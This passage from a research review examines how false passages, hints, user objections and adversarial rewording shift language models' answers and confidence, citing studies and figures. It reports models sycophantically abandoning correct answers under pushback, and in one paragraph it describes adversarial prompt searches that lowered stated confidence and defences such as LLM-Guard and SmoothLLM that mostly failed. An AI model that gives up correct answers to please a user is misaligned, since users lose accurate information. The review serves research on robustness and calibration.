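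The passage prompt also included an instruction to answer only from the sources provided. A model that repeated the false passage was following that instruction, and it could reasonably be confident about the passage's contents. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a user who asked for the truth but happened to supply a false passage.

Finally, the comparison covers only answers that flipped. It leaves out any question on which the model went from 15 right answers out of 15 to 10, although the correct answer had become less probable. It also leaves out questions with six to nine right answers, where the model was most evenly split. Selecting the largest changes makes confident errors more likely to appear.

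Zhou and colleagues could have avoided some of these problems with the samples they already had. They could have estimated the model's confidence without logits by counting how many of the 15 answers agreed on the same wrong fact. The same count for answers that stayed right would show whether the false passage had made the model less confident in those too.

### Detecting errors from hidden states

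Zhou and colleagues also trained logistic regression classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was right. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the labelled answers and tested them on the rest. Some classifiers read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and others averaged the states at several tokens, such as those with the highest or lowest epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the AUROC of two classifiers and three simpler methods, averaged over the three models.

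| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Combined uncertainty score | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Classifier on averaged tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the classifiers were hardly better than log-probability. They helped much more on TruthfulQA, where a false answer can have a high probability because people often repeat it.

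The averaging classifier and the last-token classifier have the same mean AUROC, 0.77, over all nine combinations of model and dataset, although Zhou and colleagues describe the averaging classifier as the best overall. The averaging classifier also had an advantage, because they tried several sets of tokens and reported the best one. Choosing the tokens by their uncertainty therefore doesn't seem to add much.

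These tests used ordinary questions without false passages. They support using hidden states to find a model's own mistakes, but they don't show that a classifier would catch a mistake caused by a false passage. A direct test would be to train the classifier on answers given without passages and then apply it to answers given with false passages.

### Unhelpful and contradictory search results

A retrieval system searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieved passages can mislead a model even if they aren't all false. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models ten passages that didn't help answer the question. Accuracy generally fell, confidence became more spread out and calibration error rose. Accuracy fell noticeably even on questions the models could answer without passages. Replacing one of the ten with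 a helpful passage made the models very well calibrated.

This looks more like doubt than confident error, perhaps because passages that happen to be unhelpful don't all favour the same wrong answer. Averages over many questions can't settle this, though, because a wider spread of confidence could mean that most answers became somewhat less certain, or that a few became much less certain and the others didn't change.

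Liu and colleagues found on four benchmarks that contradictory or irrelevant passages tended to make models more overconfident. This can be consistent with the previous result, because overconfidence can grow while confidence falls. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 55% and its mean confidence from 85% to 75%, its overconfidence grows from 5 points to 20. Liu and colleagues also measured the models' stated confidence, which may respond differently from their token probabilities.

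### Hints about images

Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, tested how hints affect models that answer questions about images. They recorded each model's answer, then asked the question again with a sentence claiming that a wrong option was correct. Across twelve open models and nine datasets, the models switched away from 65% of their correct answers. When the hint named the right option instead, they corrected 83% of their wrong answers.

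A harder benchmark uses only questions on which the hint had misled at least six of the twelve open models. Those models' high error rates on it are partly a result of this selection. Five closed models were not used to select the questions, so their results are more informative. GPT-4o abandoned 27% of its correct answers on questions that had misled six open models and 78% on those that had misled all twelve.

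Other hints were misleading remarks that didn't state an answer. For example, a question about a blue bus might include the comment that blue buses are rare in cities. On the easiest part of the benchmark, such remarks overturned 74% of right answers on average, compared with 46% for the direct claim. GPT-4o saw the image and answer options and wrote a separate remark for each question, so the remarks may have been more persuasive than the fixed wording of the direct claim. Repeating the direct claim two or three times made almost no difference, which fits the small effect of exact repetition in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests.

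Some of these flips might have happened without a persuasive hint. In another test, Dang and colleagues added one incorrect character or word to each question, and more than 60% of right answers became wrong. If these additions were harmless typos, many of the answers must have been unstable. If they included the letters of wrong options, they were short hints. Repeating the unchanged question would show how many answers flip by chance.

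Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models on 2,000 examples with misleading hints. Afterward, direct claims overturned only 7% of right answers, and misleading remarks overturned 33%. Average ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.23. Higher accuracy alone could explain this drop, even if the models became no better at judging their own certainty. A model with a constant confidence of 0.90 would show the same drop if its accuracy rose from 43% to 67%.

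The training also made the models less responsive to correct hints. On SEED-Bench, one of the nine datasets, false hints overturned 54% of right answers before the training and 7% after it. True hints corrected 82% of wrong answers before and 16% after. The models had mainly learned to ignore hints, which helps only when the hints are usually false. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are no guide to current models.

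### Pushback from a user or another model

A user who objects to an answer may both express disagreement and propose another answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two and finds that, for short factual answers, the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect. This is consistent with the model shifting towards one particular rival answer. It is harder to reconcile with the results on images, where remarks that didn't state an answer were often more misleading than a direct claim. The tasks differ, and some of the remarks generated for the image questions accidentally revealed the wrong answer, so the two findings may be compatible.

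*Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?", without proposing another answer, made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

Pushback can also help, because some of the answers it changes were wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for the balance. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, accuracy changes by

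$$\Delta = (1 - a)c - ak.$$

Pushback therefore improves accuracy only if $a$ is below $c/(c + k)$. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.8 to a rise of 2.4. These figures imply that it abandoned about 13% of its right answers and corrected about 37% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy changed little even though many of its answers changed. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, below its break-even point of 93.2%, so pushback raised its accuracy.

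After pushback, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had initially given a probability of at least 0.90, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2 against all the other options together. If the margin account applies, the pushback must have shifted the log-odds by more than 2.2 on some questions, while leaving most of the other confident answers in place. The same kind of objection can therefore have very different effects on different questions, so a single value of $d$ for each kind of context is too simple. The models also wrote full replies after the objection, and the reasoning in those replies may have contributed to the shift.

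In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident than it had been in its own, while a model that kept its answer didn't become less confident. The new answer was often right, and in 577 cases the debate corrected a wrong first answer that a model had given with more than 90% confidence. So although the rise in confidence resembles the prediction that a large shift produces confidence in a new answer, it is also a reasonable response to a good argument. The models' confidence also never fell below 60%, so the scores left little room to detect doubt.

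### Stated confidence under changes of wording

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how easily changes to a prompt can lower a model's stated confidence. They used an automated search to look for small wording changes, intended to preserve the meaning, that lowered this confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning.

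The table gives average results for one method, which replaced, swapped or removed words in the question. "Affected" questions are those on which the search lowered confidence.

| Model | Mean fall in confidence (points) | Questions affected | Mean fall when affected (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
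| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The models often changed their answers, but their average confidence fell only modestly. In one setting, Llama-3-8B changed every answer it had gotten right, while its average stated confidence fell from 87.8% to 77.0%. Averaged over the two main models, altering the prompt's single demonstration in the same way changed 54.6% of right answers and lowered confidence by 9.0 points.

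The search was designed to find drops in confidence, not contexts that make a model more confident in a wrong answer, so the drops it found are unsurprising. Llama-3-8B's answers were also unstable without a search. When Obadinma and Zhu added random words related to confidence to its instructions, 45% of its correct answers changed, although its average confidence fell by only 0.3 points. Words chosen by the search changed 56% of correct answers and lowered confidence by 10.3 points. For GPT-3.5-turbo, random words changed only 6% of correct answers.

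Other tests suggest that stated confidence depends only weakly on the question. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions one at a time, starting with those that most influenced the stated confidence. Answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even when most of the question was gone. In a separate test on film reviews, changes designed to cause errors lowered accuracy, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most. By contrast, telling the model to be more or less confident changed its stated confidence a great deal.

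A stated confidence of 90% in a wrong answer is therefore not good evidence that the context shifted the model's log-odds far, because the model may have said 90% without that context. Obadinma and Zhu also found that their changes widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, so neither measure can replace the other when a prompt may be misleading.

The defences tested mostly failed. A filter that rejects improbable text let most of the harmful prompts through, as did LLM-Guard, a tool that screens prompts. Two other defences altered the prompt before the model answered, one by paraphrasing it and the other, SmoothLLM, by making random changes. Even on prompts that nobody had tampered with, paraphrasing changed Llama-3-8B's stated confidence in 34% to 92% of cases, and SmoothLLM changed it in at least 71%. In one setting, paraphrasing such prompts raised average confidence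 by 25 points.

### Which studies test the explanation?

To test whether small shifts cause doubt and large ones cause confident errors, an experimenter has to vary the strength of the misleading context on the same questions and measure the probabilities of both the right answer and the competing wrong one. Experiments with demonstrations come closest to doing this. When Kossen and colleagues increased the share of random labels, the correct label lost probability well before accuracy fell. This supports the claim that small shifts cause doubt, but only for one model and one task. Bigelow and colleagues tracked the probability of a false label as they added demonstrations, which covers both doubt and confident error, but they fitted averages over many prompts. Kawada and Kellis tested the link between probability and answer directly, though only in arithmetic.

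The studies of passages, hints and pushback are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with and without a false passage, but used no passages of intermediate strength. The retrieval results show doubt only at the level of a whole dataset, and the debates in *CRAwDAD* mix good arguments with bad ones. *Not One Belief* varies the content of the objection, and its result helps explain why naming an answer is so effective. But an effect on answers alone doesn't show how confidence changes in the process.

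A simpler explanation for errors made with high stated confidence is that models state high confidence almost regardless of the prompt. To distinguish this from a large shift in log-odds, researchers could present the same false claim as a rumour, then as one source's report, then as the agreed view of several sources, and record token probabilities and stated confidence each time. If misleading context works by shifting the log-odds, the probability of the chosen answer should fall and then recover as the claim gets more support, whether or not stated confidence changes.

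## Does confidence predict which answers misleading context will overturn?

Misleading context overturns a right answer only if it removes that answer's entire log-odds margin. The margin on a clean prompt should therefore predict how much misleading evidence is needed to overturn the answer.

This works only if the context pushes every question by a similar amount. The next table compares an equal push with an unequal one that has the same average.

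| Margin on the clean prompt | Equal push | Answer | Unequal push | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | kept | 3.5 | overturned |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | kept | 1.8 | kept |
| 2 | 2.2 | overturned | 2.5 | overturned |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | overturned | 1.0 | kept |

The context overturns two of the four answers whether the push is equal or unequal. Using a small margin to predict which two gives an AUROC of 1 when the push is equal and 0.25, worse than chance, when it is unequal. Real pushes could vary for many reasons. For example, a false passage may be believable on one question and absurd on another, or a mislabelled review may closely resemble the one the model has to label.

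### False documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the prediction with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer by amounts ranging from slight to ridiculous. Models answered each question with and without the document. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model, the researchers also computed the average token probability of the answer given without the document.

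The more probable this first answer was, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a first answer with a probability near 1 is 45 percentage points less likely to be replaced than one with a probability near 0. At −0.1, the difference is only 10 points. If every document influenced the model equally strongly, adoption would fall steeply around one level of confidence, so these gentle slopes suggest that the influence varied a great deal.

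The variation came partly from how believable the altered value was. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg; the correct answer was 30. It changed its answer when the document gave 30 or 45, but kept 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Its confidence in the first answer was the same each time, so confidence can't explain which documents it followed. The model also adopted the document's answer less often when the prompt asked for reasonable judgement instead of strict reliance on the document, and its adoption rate then depended more steeply on its confidence.

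Wu and colleagues then used token probabilities to choose between the two answers. They kept the first answer if it was more probable than the one given with the document. Comparing each answer's percentile within its own set of probabilities worked better, because the two sets were distributed very differently. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Accuracy | Adopted a false document over a right answer | Kept a wrong answer over a true document |
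|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Comparing probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Comparing percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

Replacing answers at random until the model kept as many wrong answers (8.5%) gave an accuracy of 57.5%, so the token probabilities did carry useful information. But the benefit depends on how often documents are false. The error rates in the table are half of those elsewhere in the paper, apparently because they are shares of a whole test set with equal numbers of false and true documents. If so, comparing percentiles prevents about 39 errors per hundred false documents and causes about 13 per hundred true ones. It would then raise accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the documents that conflict with the model's answer are false.

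### Claims and objections from users

The strength of the evidence in documents varies from question to question. Using a fixed sentence from a user instead removes much of this variation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested such sentences on 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. They presented each multiple-choice question once alone and once after a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They recorded the lead that the model's answer had over the named option without the claim, and how much of that lead the claim removed.

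Yao and colleagues also presented the claim as an objection after the model had answered. To see whether confidence protected an answer, they sorted the questions each model got right into five groups by the size of the correct answer's lead. When the objection named an alternative, most models trained on instructions and human preferences switched away from answers with large leads nearly as often as from those with small leads. The same objection must therefore have had a much larger effect on many of the answers with large leads. Yao and colleagues interpret the switching as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

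Every model with this further training abandoned right answers more often than its original version did, at every level of certainty, even when the pushback was only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The original versions largely kept their answers. A model's clean-prompt margin may therefore be of little use for predicting what it does in a conversation, even if it predicts the effect of a claim placed before the question.

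Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a much stronger link between confidence and stability in ten frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for a moral verdict on 240 short stories and sampled 21 answers per story. They then replayed one answer, followed by a user's opinion or objection, and measured how often the verdict changed. They subtracted how often it changed in the same conversation without the user's remark. Without that control, uncertain answers would look more susceptible because they change more often anyway.

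On stories where at least 4 of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided, compared with 25.5 points over all stories. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift at any level of certainty.

Even on stories where all its sampled answers had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often after the opinion. Such stories made up most of the set, so they contributed about half of the overall effect in the three most affected models. Some of these verdicts may have been less certain than they looked, because 21 matching samples can't rule out a 13% probability of the other verdict, a margin of only 1.9.

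The two studies disagree on how much confidence protects an answer. Naming an alternative answer in the prompt can't explain the difference by itself, because the opinion in Huang and Zhang's test also asserted the opposite verdict. The studies also used different models, tasks and measures of confidence. The moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, so the results on frontier models show which answers change, but not which correct answers a false claim overturns.

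### Demonstrations and irrelevant text

No published experiment seems to have sorted questions by their clean margins and then checked which answers misleading demonstrations overturned. Such a test needs demonstrations that overturn only some answers, because no measure of confidence can predict which answers will change if they all do. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six models had an accuracy of at most 12% when all eight demonstrations had the same misleading label, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven misleading labels out of eight and 0% with eight, so the prompts with seven would give a more informative test.

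The clearest evidence on margins comes from irrelevant text. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They took the log-odds of "yes" over "no" without the passage, $m_0$, and found that a straight line predicted the log-odds with it:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b.$$

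In the main comparison of two models on four benchmarks, this line explained 74% to 90% of the variance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. A "yes" should therefore turn into a "no" if $m_0$ is below 1.05/0.55 = 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.87. As expected, the answers that changed were mostly those with small margins.

Whether an answer changes depends on the direction of the push as well as the size of the margin. With the same line, a "no" at $m_0 = -0.5$ moves to −1.3, so an answer that was barely ahead becomes more certain, even though confidence alone would rank it among the answers most likely to change.

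The right threshold also depends on how the prompt introduces the added text. On one benchmark, adding an unrelated passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. Introducing the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image" raised this to 42%. A threshold fitted to one kind of prompt could therefore fail badly on another, even if margins still ranked the questions well by how likely their answers were to change.

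### Indirect evidence from other disturbances

Tests with disturbances that contain no false claims can also show when margins predict changes in a model's answers. This evidence is indirect because noise, unlike a misleading prompt, gives the model no reason to choose a wrong answer.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, studied changes to the software that runs a model. Settings that should not affect the output can alter rounding errors, and one changed token can change the rest of a written solution. Rane ran Qwen3 4B Instruct on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Seven such settings each switched 1.5% to 1.8% of the answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy stayed within one point. Reordering the same requests had about as much effect.

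Small log-probability gaps between the two most probable tokens predicted which answers changed, with an AUROC of 0.89. Rane measured this gap at each position and used its 10th percentile over the whole output. The tenth of questions with the smallest values contained 70% of the changes. But output length alone had an AUROC of 0.88, because longer answers have more places where a token can change and also tend to have smaller gaps. Storing some of the model's numbers at lower precision disturbed the output more and also changed answers with moderate gaps, and the AUROC dropped to 0.78. The analysis was exploratory and covered one small model.

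Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked whether stability shows anything about an answer that its confidence doesn't. They worked with image classifiers and made six slight edits to each image, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness. If $\gamma$ is the gap between the two highest logits and $\Delta$ is the list of changes an edit makes to all the logits, then the label can change only if

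$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

The clean output already gives $\gamma$, so checking stability adds information about correctness only if edits move the logits of wrong answers differently from those of right answers with the same clean output. On clean images, the size of the movement barely distinguished right from wrong answers among predictions with similar margins (AUROC 0.515).

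A score combining stable labels with stable confidence also detected errors less well than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.88 for one group of networks, and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Stability was more useful when the original confidence was unreliable. On images altered to fool the classifier, it separated altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. It also helped with some noisy images, but the gain did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of change.

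The inequality applies to any classifier with logits, including a language model choosing between labels. It is not clear whether its two conditions for usefulness extend to misleading text. For example, if a prompt already contains a false claim, the confidence measured on that prompt may be misleading, and further edits to the prompt might reveal this.

### Adding distractions on purpose

Some researchers instead use misleading hints to measure a model's confidence. Xiong and colleagues added such hints to questions and counted how often the model kept its original answer, which requires another run of the model for each hint. They compared this method with simple resampling and with paraphrasing the question, testing five models, including GPT-3, Vicuna 13B and GPT-4, on common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. Sampling several answers generally helped to identify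 wrong ones, but no technique was best throughout, and professional questions remained difficult.

CaliDist, the method of Jawad and Caragea, lowers the original confidence $p$ when distractors change the model's answer or its confidence. It uses one distractor for each label the model didn't choose. A distractor can assert the label, suggest it as a question, or insert a misleading remark into the text being classified. For $k$ distractors, with confidence $p_j$ in the answer after distractor $j$, the two measures of instability are

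$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\,\text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j\Bigr|.$$

Suppose a model first labels a review "positive" at 0.95. After a distractor for "neutral" it still answers "positive", at 0.85, but after one for "negative" it switches to "negative", at 0.60. Then $\mu$ is 0.60/2 = 0.30 and $\delta$ is 0.95 − 0.725 = 0.225. The reliability score is

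$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon},$$

which here is about 3.1. The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero. The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 10, then uses up to 200 questions with known answers to fit the curve that turns a score into the factor multiplying $p$.

The formula has a weakness. If a model switched to the wrong label after every distractor but was 95% confident each time, $\mu$ would be 0.95 and $\delta$ would be zero. With the suggested $\epsilon$ of $10^{-10}$, the raw score would be 500 million, far above that of the steadier review. Identical confidence values should be rare with token probabilities but could be common with stated confidence, because models often repeat the same round number.

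The next table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over seven tasks for the open models and three for the closed ones. The tasks include judging whether one text follows from another, recognising paraphrases and solving algebra problems. The CaliDist ranges cover the three kinds of distractor.

| Model and type of confidence | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Agreement of 15 samples | CaliDist |
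|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, token probability | 15.2 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 4.1–4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, token probability | 26.3 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 3.8–5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, token probability | 20.6 | – | 19.9 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | 4.3–5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated | 11.9 | – | – | 10.9–12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated | 12.7 | – | – | 12.3–13.0 |

With token probabilities, CaliDist had by far the lowest ECE on average. But some of the gain could come from lowering overconfident scores in general, which doesn't require distractors. For Llama-3.1-8B, temperature scaling had almost the same Brier score as CaliDist (0.182 versus 0.180 to 0.181). For Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling barely helped, which is surprising because a high enough temperature can bring average confidence down to chance. The search may have covered too narrow a range of temperatures.

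AUROC gives better evidence that the distractors added information, since lowering every confidence by the same factor can't improve it. Qwen3-8B's average AUROC across four tasks rose from 0.62 to 0.70. This differs from the result on clean images, perhaps because the language model's original confidence predicted its errors poorly, or because misleading text tests an answer in a way that slight image edits don't.

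Stated confidence worked much less well on the closed models, where ECE hardly changed. On the open models ECE usually fell, but it rose from 3.2 to 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B on sentence completion, contrary to Jawad and Caragea's claim that it fell "in every single setting". These weaker results matter because many of the newest closed models don't return token probabilities.

In the published compute comparison, CaliDist used three runs per question, compared with 15 for agreement, and about a quarter as many tokens. It still takes more computation than reading the original confidence once, and the amount grows with the number of labels. A task with ten topic labels, for example, needs nine distractors as well as the original question.

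### Are stable answers true?

A false belief can also resist misleading hints if the model holds it firmly. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that misleading hints leave 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones unchanged. An unchanged answer is then right 81% of the time. If the wrong answers are as stable as the right ones, the figure stays at 70%, and stability doesn't help identify which answers are right.

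Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy often exceeded 80% or 90% among answers with an instability $\mu$ of at most 0.2. Stability was therefore a useful sign of correctness on their tasks, but some stable answers were wrong, and CaliDist leaves confidence in those errors relatively high.

In *ClashEval*, models kept right answers much more often than wrong ones when a document contradicted them. GPT-4o kept 33% of its right answers when the document was false and 4% of its wrong answers when the document was true. This comparison probably exaggerates the link between an answer's stability and its correctness, because some false documents contained absurd values and true documents may be more convincing. A fairer test would contradict both right and wrong answers with false claims of similar plausibility.

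Confidence can also predict which answers will change even when it is a poor predictor of which are correct. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the correct answers with the lowest confidence changed most often under pressure, at a rate of 9.3%, but confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.57.

A mismatch between training and test data can make errors stable across a whole dataset. When Kalita and Singh tested classifiers on retinal scans, only 57% to 66% of their labels were right, but 91% to 94% stayed the same after slight edits. This was partly because 47% of the training scans were normal, compared with a quarter of the test scans. Training had biased the classifiers toward the normal label, and slight edits did not remove that bias. Correcting for the difference closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and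 consistency.

Written reasoning can have a similar effect. In arithmetic tests, Huang and Zhang inserted a pre-written derivation into the model's earlier reply before the user objected. They found that a derivation could make the model more likely to keep its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.
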